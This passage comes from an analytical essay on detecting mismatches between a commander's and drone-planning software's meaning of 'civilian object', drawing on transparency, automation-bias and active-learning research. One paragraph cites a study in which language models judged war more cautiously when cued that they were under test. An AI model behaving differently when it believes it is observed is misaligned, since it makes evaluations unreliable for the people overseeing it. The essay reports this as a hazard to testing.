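Whether an officer can see a category mismatch in a plan preview depends first on scale. Suppose the area is a square 10 kilometres on a side, viewed on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. With the whole square in view, each pixel covers about nine metres, and a 15-metre farmhouse is less than two pixels wide. If the officer zooms in until a pixel covers half a metre, the house is easy to see, but the village pump, perhaps a metre across, is only two pixels wide. At that zoom the screen shows about 0.52 square kilometres, so checking the whole area takes about 193 screens, or 32 minutes at ten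 seconds each.

The picture also has to be recent and show the feature that puts the object in the category. In a farming district, where most roofs belong to civilians, a roof is a fair cue for "civilian object" but a poor one for "house with people in it". The officer also has to examine the places where the preview shows nothing, even though the circles and the route draw attention elsewhere. Even when the pictures are available, people may not act on them, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

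Software could narrow the search by marking every roof outside a circle. The officer would then accept or dismiss each marked roof, including the farmhouse's, but would still miss the pump.

### Experiments on agent transparency

Researchers have tested many ways of making previews more informative, usually under the name of transparency. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines transparency as the understandability and predictability of a system. Most military experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, which sorts what an agent displays into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's goals and plan, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 its predictions and their uncertainty.

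*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on a simplified version of IMPACT. Participants managed a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup, and the participant chose one. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

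In three of every eight missions, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of information from outside the agent, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. As transparency increased, participants made better choices and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time. According to Barnes and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong plans and rejected fewer right ones at the two higher levels of transparency.

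Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a category mismatch, because the agent lacked something the commander meant. But Barnes and colleagues explain that participants received alerts, which supported the preferred plan in 63% of missions and the backup in the other 37%. The missing information was therefore on the screen, and one of the two plans was always right. The drone commander receives no alert about the farmhouse. A backup plan would not help, because the planner would compute it from the same layer and leave out the same 30 objects.

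A series of Australian experiments has since used a different task, in which students see two uncrewed vehicles on a map and choose the better one for a mission. They compare travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, using weights that change from mission to mission. Yellow symbols mark conditions such as rain or traffic that alter a vehicle's scores. An aid recommends one vehicle. In the high-transparency version, it also shows bar charts of the scores it calculated and the conditions it took into account. When the aid's advice is wrong, it has missed a condition or miscalculated the effect of one.

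In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions with an aid that was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, they decided faster and accepted more of the correct advice, but they rejected no more of the incorrect advice. They were also more inclined to agree with the aid.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in its first experiment, in which 73 students used an aid that was right 80% of the time. The students accepted right advice 92% of the time with high transparency and 88% with low. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice with high transparency, and if anything slightly worse. When they could choose whether to see the extra information, they asked for it on only 39% of missions, and 12 of the 73 never did. A combined analysis of the group's work still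 shows that transparency makes people's use of such aids more accurate overall, so these results cast doubt only on whether it helps people catch bad advice.

The advice itself may discourage scrutiny. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students complete 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The students chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without. Those who saw the charts also judged whether the information in them was accurate, and they did this slightly better without a recommendation (94%) than with one (93%).

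A difference of one percentage point matters little in practice. The high scores are more interesting, because some of the errors were omissions, in which a symbol on the map was missing from the chart. The scores combine missions with and without errors, so they don't measure how often people spotted omissions. But people can evidently notice omissions when the omitted item is on the same screen, they have been trained to look for it, and they learn after each mission whether they were right. A commander looking at imagery under a plan has at most the first of these advantages.

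| Experiment | Why the advice was wrong | Where participants could find out | What more transparency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | The agent lacked the commander's intent or new intelligence | An alert | Improved both acceptance and rejection |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | The aid missed or miscalculated a condition | The map and a message window | Improved acceptance only |
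| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | The same | The same | Improved acceptance only |
| Gegoff and colleagues | The same | The same | Improved choices only alongside a recommendation |

Participants in the vehicle-choice experiments had no category difference to detect, because the student and the aid both used "fuel consumption" for the number beside the fuel-gauge symbol. Mercado and colleagues' participants had information that the agent lacked, but the page of alerts pointed out the conflict. Researchers could easily design a direct test of whether people notice a category difference. They could tell participants that "vehicle" includes motorcycles, give the agent a class that includes only cars and larger vehicles, and count how many people approve a preview that promises to report all vehicles.

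In the first experiment of *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants used a decision aid to avoid collisions between ships. Only some were told which attributes of the situation the aid used, and they followed its advice more and performed better. A commander could use the same kind of information to learn that "civilian object" means a map layer. But the benefit came through greater compliance, which would be the wrong response to a layer with 30 omissions.

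### Automation bias

People who use an automated aid sometimes rely on its output instead of looking for information themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer that monitored the gauges and announced events needing a response. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who watched the gauges without help. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

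People using an automated aid make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, and an error of omission when they miss an event the aid does not mention. The 30 objects without circles make errors of omission more likely. An officer planning on a blank map would have to ask where the civilians are, but one who sees 170 circles already drawn may assume the map shows them.

A preview's good record makes the problem worse. The National Academies' glossary lists the "lumberjack effect", the finding that more automation improves performance when it works but makes people more dependent on it, so they may do worse when it fails. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice from an aid they knew to be less reliable, but not from one they knew to be highly reliable. A commander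 whose spot checks have all succeeded has good reason to consider the preview highly reliable.

Explanations reduce complacency in some conditions. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes a study in which people guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants were less complacent and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), the gain disappeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that the age was ambiguous and hard to interpret. Dates printed on each layer of a plan preview could be hard to interpret too. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, explanations seemed to hurt the performance of people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone.

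Greater vigilance also has limits. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a message told participants to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate. Their accuracy did not improve, even though a careful check could have helped in that task. Automation bias is a failure to use available evidence, but a commander who has only the preview has no evidence about the farmhouse. Even a commander with no bias could therefore study the 170 circles for an hour and still approve the plan.

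### Confidence scores and stated assumptions

Designers often propose that a system display how sure it is. Suppose the drone software simulates wind and navigation errors and reports a 99% chance that the route will comply with the order. What it has calculated is

P(distance to x ≥ 200 metres, for every x in M) = 0.99

The commander wants the same probability for every x in H. If the route passes over the farmhouse, that probability is close to zero. Running more simulations cannot close the gap, because every simulated flight takes place in a world with 170 civilian objects.

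Confidence displays have had mixed results even where the system represents everything that matters. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half of the students saw whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When confidence was lower, these students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and overall they did no better than students who saw no confidence information. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates in their second experiment. But in a follow-up to Mercado and colleagues' study, Kimberly Stowers and colleagues found that displaying uncertainty improved choices, most clearly by helping people reject wrong plans.

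Stowers and colleagues' result is encouraging for problems such as fog of unknown thickness, where the agent represents both fog and speed and can report uncertainty about how one will affect the other. The drone software, however, has one binding for "civilian object" and 170 definite entries, so it would report high confidence in the plan that most needs checking.

An aid that learns to predict its own mistakes could run into the same difficulty. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues are preparing to test one called Cognitive Shadow, which models people's decisions and estimates how reliable its own advice is in each situation. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (2026) reports their baseline without the aid, in which 35 people sorted 30 vessels in each scenario by counting warning signs, such as a switched-off tracking transponder. A vessel with up to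 two signs was friendly, three or four made it uncertain, and five or more made it suspect.

Participants were right about 81% of the time, and their mistakes tended towards the less threatening label. In the three main scenarios they identified only 60–75% of the suspect vessels. If the aid learns from decisions like these, its "suspect" category may be narrower than the rule's. Its estimate of its own reliability could then be very high when measured against the participants' decisions, even if it misses many of the same suspect vessels. A commander who considers one particular sign decisive would be using a third definition of "suspect".

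Listing a plan's assumptions works better when the list contains something the operator can recognise as wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that says its plan takes account of constraints x, y and z. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that z no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it. But if a constraint is missing from the list, the operator has to think of it unprompted. An assumption such as "treats unlisted houses as open ground" will appear only if a designer has already thought of it.

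MITRE's *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) recommends that designers show information sources, uncertainty and the limits of the technology. The sources are probably the most useful of these for category mismatch, since the label "protected-sites layer" at least identifies what the system used in place of the commander's category. Designers could also display what the world model contains but the plan did not use. If a drone's camera had already labelled the farmhouse "building", the preview could show it as a building without a circle, though it still could not show whether anyone lives there.

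### Planners and users with different vocabularies

Research on explainable planning starts from the idea that a person may reject a good plan because the person and the planner have different models of the task. In 2017 Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Yu Zhang and Subbarao Kambhampati proposed treating explanation as model reconciliation. Suppose a rescue robot takes a longer route because its model correctly shows that rubble blocks a corridor, while its supervisor's map shows the corridor clear. The robot compares its model with its estimate of the supervisor's and looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make the plan look optimal to the supervisor. In this case, it only needs to tell the supervisor that the corridor is blocked.

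This method could expose the missing farmhouse if the commander asked why the route passed over it. The answer would be that the farmhouse is not a civilian object in the planner's model, and the commander would immediately see the problem. If the commander didn't ask, the method would depend on the planner's estimate of what the commander believes. If designers built that estimate from the same protected-sites layer, it would match the planner's own model, and the method would find nothing to explain. The method also corrects the person's model to match the robot's. That is sensible for rubble, which the robot has detected, but for the meaning of an order the robot's model should be corrected to match the commander's, because the commander has the authority to decide what the order means.

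This form of model reconciliation also requires both models to use the same terms. Sreedharan and colleagues dropped that requirement in work presented in 2022 on planners whose internal representations mean nothing to a user. The user explains a concept by supplying situations where it does and doesn't hold, and software trains a classifier to recognise it. The system can then explain in the user's terms why an alternative plan would fail or cost more. The researchers tested this on the video game Montezuma's Revenge and variants of the puzzle game Sokoban. Utkarsh Soni and colleagues applied a similar idea to preferences, so that a user could teach an agent a new concept and have the agent avoid it.

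This is much closer to what the drone commander needs, because the binding would come from the commander's examples instead of a table written years earlier. But the games are easy test cases. Everything relevant to a move in Sokoban is on the screen, so a classifier has the data it needs to learn the user's concept. If a drone's sensors return the same data for an inhabited farmhouse and an empty one, no number of examples will teach the software to tell them apart, and the designers would have to add another data source, such as electricity records.

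## Testing categories with examples and boundary cases before execution

Users taught the Sokoban planner a concept by sorting situations into those that fit and those that didn't. A commander can use the same kind of sorting to test drone software before launch. The commander and the software each sort the same objects, and comparing the two lists shows where they differ.

A probe is a concrete example presented to the commander, the system or both to see whether each places it in a category. For instance, "Would you keep the drones 200 metres from the village pump?" tests whether the pump counts as a "civilian object". The commander can answer in seconds without defining the term, and an engineer can check whether the software sets that boundary around the pump. Some probes are boundary cases, which are examples near the edge of a category, where small differences in meaning change the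 answer.

Robot builders have often skipped this step. Mavridis (2014) observes in *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* that designers of early talking robots mostly gave each word the meaning they thought it should have for the robot. Mavridis contrasts this with an "empirical" meaning, which researchers find by studying how people use the word. For an order, only the commander's usage matters, so a short interview can replace a survey.

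### The procedure

1. Someone who knows the area chooses the examples.
2. The commander labels each one as inside or outside the category, without seeing the system's answers.
3. The system labels the same examples, using the software that will plan the mission.
4. Someone compares the answers and marks each disagreement.
5. The commander and an engineer look for the property behind each disagreement.
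6. The engineer changes the software, or the commander changes the order, and they test again with the old examples and some new ones.

The commander should answer first because a machine's answer can influence a person's. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, a 2025 study of ambiguous video labelling, found that people who started from AI-drafted labels agreed with each other more than people who started from scratch (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper presents this as a benefit, since the drafts reduced random variation. But a commander who drifts towards the system's answers would hide the disagreements the test is meant to find.

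The third step has to use the planning software, not a language model that only describes the plan. Real objects work better than invented ones. If an engineer invents a school in a former barracks and enters "school" in its record, the planner will probably handle it correctly, but the real layer may still list the building as a barracks.

Where a language model helps to interpret orders, the engineer should also avoid telling it that it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that, with such a cue, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor in nine of the 20 models' judgements about war. If a model is more careful in a test than on a mission, the probe results would look better than they should.

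For the fifth step, it is useful to confront the commander with a similar case. *Talking Back* (2025) describes a system that challenges a user who has put two very similar examples in different classes. The user might explain the difference, for instance by replying that some property is much larger in one of them, or might realise that one of the labels was a mistake and withdraw it. The engineer should also check whether the system's own class was supposed to cover the object. If it was, the disagreement is a recognition error, and changing the definition won't help.

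### A session on "civilian object"

Suppose the reconnaissance drones are about to fly over a new district under the same order, to report vehicles and stay 200 metres from every civilian object. A liaison officer who has visited the district picks eight real objects there. The commander uses the officer's descriptions to decide whether each one is a civilian object, and an engineer checks whether the planner draws a 200-metre circle around it.

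| Object | Commander | System | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic in a concrete building | Yes | Yes | None |
| School in a former barracks | Yes | No | The layer is older than the school |
| School that enemy troops have taken over | No | Yes | The layer is older than the occupation |
| Clinic in tents | Yes | No | The layer holds only permanent buildings |
| Farmhouse with a family living in it | Yes | No | The layer leaves out private homes |
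| Similar farmhouse, abandoned | No | No | None |
| Village pump | Yes | No | The layer holds only buildings |
| Parked fuel truck | No | No | None |

The commander is again using the term more narrowly than the law does, this time to mean places where low-flying drones would disturb or endanger people.

The two farmhouses differ only in whether anyone lives there, so the commander's opposite answers show that occupancy matters. The software gives the same answer for both because neither is on the layer. If the officer had asked only about the abandoned one, the commander and the software would have agreed, and the officer would have missed their disagreement about occupied homes.

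The commander and the software also agree on excluding the fuel truck, but this agreement is suspect because their reasons differ. The commander excludes it because the drones are supposed to report vehicles, while the software excludes it because its layer contains no vehicles. The officer then changes one fact and asks about a fuel truck that supplies the tent clinic's generator. The commander now includes the truck, but the software still excludes it.

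Some repairs are straightforward. The liaison officer gets a current list of schools from the district education office, because correcting only the two schools in the table would leave any other outdated entries in place. An aid agency supplies a map of wells and pumps. For the clinic, the engineer adds a rule that draws a circle around anything the camera software labels a tent.

Occupancy is harder because the software cannot store it. The engineer proposes treating every house as inhabited. The commander accepts this, even though it would needlessly close up to 1.5 square kilometres if the district has 12 abandoned houses.

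When they repeat the original eight probes, the commander and the software agree on seven. They now disagree only on the abandoned farmhouse, and the commander knows about that disagreement. They then try three new probes: a barn where a displaced family sleeps, an army tent, and the truck at the clinic. The software gets all three wrong. It has no rule for barns, it keeps the drones away from any vehicles parked beside the army tent, and it ignores the truck. With only the original probes, the repairs would have looked nearly perfect, because the engineer had designed them around those probes.

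### Questions from the system and cases from the commander

In the session, people chose all the examples. Software can also choose them, which computer scientists call active learning when the software uses the answers to improve itself. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that can show a person one case and ask whether it satisfies the rule they intend, or ask them for a hint in ordinary language.

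The learner never asks users whether its whole rule is correct, because non-experts cannot be expected to judge that. Asking a commander to approve a plan preview is close to asking that question. A commander can say whether the pump is a "civilian object" even if they cannot say whether a definition of the term is right.

Like KnowNo, the household robot in *CIRRA* (2026) asks for help only when an instruction has more than one possible interpretation. If exactly one skill and location match, it does not ask, so a category mismatch could go unnoticed.

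The wording of the questions also matters. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) argue in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* that hard-to-answer questions lead to wrong or uncertain replies, and so to more questions. Their robot therefore weighs how easily a person can answer against how well the answer would separate the candidates. For a commander, "Should the drones stay away from this tent?" is probably easier to answer than "Does this category include temporary medical structures?"

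Commanders and their staff can supply cases that the software would never generate, such as a farmhouse missing from its map. But they tend to think of problems they have met before. A commander might not have heard about a tent clinic that opened last week, and a liaison officer might know nothing about fuel trucks. It makes sense to get examples from both people and the software, and to ask more than one person.

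### How many probes are enough

Let e be the share of relevant cases that the commander and the system label differently. If someone draws n cases at random, the probability that all of them miss the disagreement is

(1 − e)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

| Share labelled differently | Random probes for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that eight random probes find one |
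|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 94% |
| 15% | 19 | 73% |
| 5% | 59 | 34% |
| 1% | 299 | 8% |

In the first example, the layer left out 30 of 200 objects, or 15%. The table lists 19 probes for that rate, one more than the earlier calculation gave, because the table's formula allows the same object to come up twice.

If someone can select probes so that 30% of them expose a disagreement, nine probes are enough instead of 299, even when the disagreement affects only 1% of all cases. However, the share of disagreements among selected probes does not estimate e. The officer in the worked session found disagreements in five of eight probes, but the software was not necessarily wrong about 63% of the district.

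Finding no disagreement in a small sample is weak evidence that the commander and the system apply a category the same way. Even if they disagreed on 31% of cases, eight random probes would have a 5% chance of showing no disagreement.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, meaning that missing a disagreement on one probe does not make a miss on the next more likely. Mapping errors often violate this assumption because they cluster. Suppose surveyors skipped 5% of the villages and mapped the rest perfectly. An officer who takes ten probes from each of six villages has 60 probes but effectively only six draws, because all the probes in a village succeed or fail together. The chance of finding the problem is then about 26%, not 95%.

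A test that finds one disagreement may miss others. A commander who discovers the missing pumps, for example, has learned nothing about the tents. If the 5% consists of five unrelated problems that each affect 1% of cases, 59 random probes have only a 45% chance of exposing any particular one.

### Four ways to choose probes

| Method | What it picks | Strength | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
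| Random draws | Any relevant case | Gives an honest estimate of e | Rare disagreements, unless the sample is large |
| Uncertainty | Cases where the model's top answers nearly tie | Finds the edge of the machine's class | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement among models | Cases that several models label differently | Can find one model's confident mistakes | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Pairs that differ in one property | Two near-identical cases | Shows which property matters | Properties nobody thought to vary |

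A common measure of uncertainty is the margin between a model's two highest probabilities. If a detector gives a shed 51% for "house" and 49% for "barn", the margin is two percentage points, and the shed is a good case to ask about. The protected-sites layer contains entries without probabilities, so this measure doesn't apply to it.

Even with probabilities, this method misses cases where the model is highly confident and wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls these cases "unknown unknowns", points out that ordinary active learning cannot find them, and proposes an algorithm that uses a fixed number of questions to search for them. Most of the mismatches in the worked session would be of this kind.

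To compare several models, researchers often count their votes. If v_y of the |C| models choose label y, the vote entropy is

−Σ (v_y / |C|) log₂ (v_y / |C|)

With four models, a unanimous vote scores 0, a three-to-one split scores 0.81, and a tie scores 1. The cases with the highest scores go to the person. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) warns that duplicate models can inflate this score. For example, including a copy of the one dissenting model would change a three-to-one split to three-to-two and raise the score to 0.97 without adding any information.

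The models also need different sources of information, because planners that use the same map layer all lack whatever it omits. A more useful group would be a planner, a map of building outlines, a camera detector and a language model that reads aid workers' reports, because some of them would have information about the farmhouse.

Tests of these methods give reason for caution about the 30% hit rate in the formula. *probly* (2026) compared many ways of measuring uncertainty. On data in tables, none beat simple margin sampling, and most did not beat a standard model trained on randomly chosen examples. Where groups of models did better, it was mainly because their predictions were more accurate to begin with. But margin sampling does not always work well. The review *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites a comparison of seven strategies for labelling environmental sound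 recordings in which it was the only one that never beat random choice. The review adds that such strategies can do no better than random choice, or worse, when a model starts with few labels or when conditions change, and a drone arriving in a new district may face both.

These experiments measured how quickly a model improved, not how quickly people found a difference in meaning, so the hit rate for a commander's probes is still unknown. An officer who knows the district might well exceed 30%. The officer in the worked session did, but that session was invented, so it isn't evidence of what a real officer would achieve.

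### Evidence from teaching with near-identical examples

Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence for pairs in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*. They built Mocha, a tool that teaches software a person's concept. In their example, someone defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between, and the tool prompts them to say whether grilled cheese counts. Grilled cheese fits the definition except for the meat, so the answer shows whether meat was essential.

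In the experiment, 18 people labelled either restaurant and shop reviews or sentences from tales, using their own interpretation of labels such as "service" and "fearful". Mocha learned a rule from their labels. A language model then wrote new sentences that matched the rule but seemed to fit a different label, and the participants labelled those too.

Adding these examples to the training data improved the software's match with 16 of the 18 people. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the average rose from about 0.52 to 0.72, though one participant's model fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The comparison somewhat favors these examples over ordinary ones, because the software also had more labels to learn from.

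Some participants changed their minds as they worked. One decided that "service" should include remarks about the staff, and another decided that a doctor's office sells service as its product. A commander may also have a change of mind after hearing about the fuel truck at the clinic. Because the commander's category can change during a session, the engineer should review the earlier answers.

### Why clear cases belong in the test

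Clear examples are worth testing as well as boundary cases, even though people would expect disagreement at the boundaries. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation with cartoon faces in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*. In the first experiment, 253 people adjusted features such as the mouth and eyebrows to make faces look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Each person changed one feature and passed the face on to the next. In the second experiment, 684 other people rated 1,028 of the faces on six emotions.

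As expected, people disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces were positive or negative. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, against 0.72 for happy ones and 0.71 for sad ones. But when people rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. Ratings of sadness varied only slightly less for clear cases than for ambiguous ones.

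People agreed more closely about the emotion a face did not show than about the one it did. Their ratings of how sad the happy faces looked varied less than their ratings of how happy those faces looked (0.46 against 0.59).

The results show that testers cannot assume agreement about typical cases and check only the boundary cases, especially with a machine, which may not distinguish typical cases from others. The participants used sliders, however, so two people who disagreed about how happy a face was might both have called it happy. The results are therefore not evidence that people often disagree about whether a clear case belongs in a category.

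The commander never saw the inhabited farmhouse as a boundary case, so an officer looking only for borderline examples might have left it out. A balanced set of examples would include a few typical members of the category, a few things that plainly don't belong and several boundary cases.

### Repairing the category

Once someone has found the property behind a disagreement, the software may need to have a feature added, broadened or removed. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that makes all three changes in response to a spoken or written correction. When a user tells a robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, FLEX adds a feature for distance from the laptop. It then broadens "laptop" to "electronics" and removes a feature for an irrelevant bowl.

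In seven simple navigation tasks, FLEX scored at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the task required nothing more, but 0.59 when the robot had to generalise. An engineer who only adds the village pump to a layer is doing the same as the second method, and the addition may not cover a well in the next village.

In a 12-person study, participants rated FLEX higher than the add-only method on how well it understood their intent. However, the screen showed them the correct path beside the robot's path, an advantage a commander lacks. FLEX also relies on a language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, handles widely held preferences but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX might generalise from one tent clinic to all tents, as the engineer did in the worked session, and only a new probe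 about an army tent would reveal the mistake.

A robot can also help by saying which property it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a mug. In one condition, the robot named the property it had not learned well, such as distance from a laptop, before asking for more demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would currently move, and in a third, it gave no guidance.

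Demonstrations improved what the robot learned only when the robot named the property, raising its score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot move. The differences are small, and the learning software gave extra weight to the named property, which may explain part of the gain. Still, watching the robot was no better than having no guidance, which is another reason not to rely on a preview of the drones' route.

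In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) propose repeating a cycle of diagnosis, repair and checking until the remaining difference no longer matters to the task. They note that a small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than a large one about something peripheral. So the commander could reasonably accept circles around abandoned houses but not a missing circle around an inhabited barn. They derived the framework from earlier research and worked examples, and have not yet tested whether it helps people reach agreement faster.

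### Properties the machine cannot represent

The most serious limit is that when the software generates probes from its own features, it cannot vary a property it does not represent. It can generate questions about houses that are larger, taller or further from a road, but if it has no property for occupancy, it cannot produce two houses that differ only in occupancy.

The commander's answers may even seem to confirm the wrong rule. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes an experiment in which a person tried to teach a robot to keep away from the person's body. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, but it had one for distance from a laptop, and the two distances were correlated. The robot inferred that it should avoid the laptop, and further demonstrations made it more certain.

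If every inhabited house in a drone's test cases stands beside a road and every abandoned one stands up a track, software that stores distance from roads could easily reproduce all the commander's answers without representing occupancy. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) calls this problem feature confusion and expects that enough varied input will eventually rule out every wrong explanation. An inhabited house up a track would rule out this one, but a person has to think of including it.

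Testers can broaden the search by including at least one test case for each common source of mismatch, such as outdated records, differences in granularity and categories that depend on purpose. For example, a hospital compound that the map stores as a single point would test granularity, and a grain store that looks exactly like an ammunition store would test purpose.

Pictures alone make poor probes for the same reason. A photograph of the former barracks may not show that it is now a school, so the commander could give the wrong answer too. The commander should get the facts a well-briefed person would have, including an object's use and recent history, and the system should get only what it will have on the mission.

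Sometimes a machine can collect the missing evidence itself. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) reports experiments in which a robot moved to get a better view before asking its user to clarify. A drone could similarly circle a farmhouse and look for signs that people live there, such as washing on a line. But its cameras could not show whether the farmhouse changed owners last month or whether anyone plans to store shells in the barn tonight.

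### Inconsistent answers and limited time

The comparison treats the commander's answers as correct, but people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven labels, and repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. Interpreting a myth leaves more room for judgement than recognising a school, and the study tested only one reader.

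Other people are more consistent in their own judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of answers from language models and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed with one another much less, with a correlation of 0.445 on whether the answers were alike in meaning.

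A commander who makes a mistake on 5% of probes would create about three false disagreements in a set of 59. The liaison officer can catch some of these by repeating a few probes later in the session in a different order. If an answer changes, the commander may have been careless, or may not have decided what the order means in that case. Either way, it is better to settle the answer before an engineer changes the software to fit it.

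Time may be the tightest constraint. Mocha's users labelled about 85 sentences in 25 minutes when the screen highlighted what had changed, and about 70 when it didn't. At the faster rate, 59 probes would take about 17 minutes and 299 would take nearly an hour and a half. A commander would presumably need longer to judge a building than to read a sentence, and checking each answer against the planner would add more time.

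Staff could prepare a set of probes before an operation and reuse it, which would save most of the effort of choosing them. The commander's answers are less reusable, because a word's meaning depends on the purpose of the order. The parked fuel truck doesn't count as a "civilian object" when drones have to report vehicles, but it might if the next order is to protect everything a village needs for the winter.

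### Military research so far

There appears to be no published field trial of this procedure in military tasking. The closest work comes from In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the programme's aim as developing algorithms for battlefield triage that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people.

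In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff. Each answered questions about difficult triage decisions, such as whether to treat members of their own unit first, and then judged decisions by AI systems that matched their answers to different degrees. In forced choices, they picked an AI aligned with them over an unaligned baseline 85% of the time. They also trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, although the correlation was weak (about 0.22).

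British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* explains that researchers first measured the medics' priorities in desktop and virtual-reality scenarios, then showed them decisions that did or did not match those priorities. The medics learned only afterwards that the decisions came from AI.

Both trials show that military staff can answer questions about concrete cases and that researchers can compare their answers with a machine's. But the trials measured priorities, not which people or things a word covers. A medic and an AI could agree that their own unit comes first and still disagree about whether an attached interpreter belongs to it.

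Other military tests use standard questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) scores language models against doctrine, including rules on hostile intent, and several older models such as GPT-4o exceeded 93% in most categories. *WARBENCH* (2026) checks models' decisions in 136 scenarios against expert-written criteria. A model can do well on either test and still apply "hostile" differently from a commander who has just narrowed it to one brigade, because neither test includes questions for that commander.

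Some proposals come closer to this kind of testing. DARPA's ASIMOV programme generates variations of a scenario with increasing ethical difficulty and treats the commander's intent as central. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* argues that the armed forces should test AI as they would test junior staff officers, on how well it interprets intent and handles ambiguity. With little extra work, either approach could also test whether the commander and the system apply a category in the same way. An evaluator with a scenario that already includes a school could move troops into the building, ask both the commander and the system whether it still counts as a civilian object, and compare their answers.

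## Narrowing the task to categories a machine can apply

If a commander says that the occupied school no longer counts as a civilian object, but the system still draws a circle around it, engineers can try to correct the system's category. The commander can also give the system a narrower task, in which the difference does little harm. The commander's category (H) and the machine's (M) need to agree only on W, the set of objects the team actually meets. Correcting the software changes M, while narrowing the task changes W or replaces H with a category that sensors can follow more closely.

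The reconnaissance drones, for example, could get an order that doesn't mention civilian objects. Staff would draw a corridor over farmland, 10 kilometres long and 500 metres wide, and tell the drones to stay inside it. Software can apply this order almost exactly because it consists of coordinates. People still have to decide what counts as a civilian object, but only in the corridor and the 200 metres around it. On the screen described earlier, that takes about 20 views, or just over three minutes at ten seconds each, compared with 193 views for the whole area. An officer with recent pictures would then have time to zoom in far enough to see the village pump. However, the drones would report only the vehicles they can see from the corridor.

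Proposals for limiting autonomous weapons rely on the same idea.

### Targets that are military by nature

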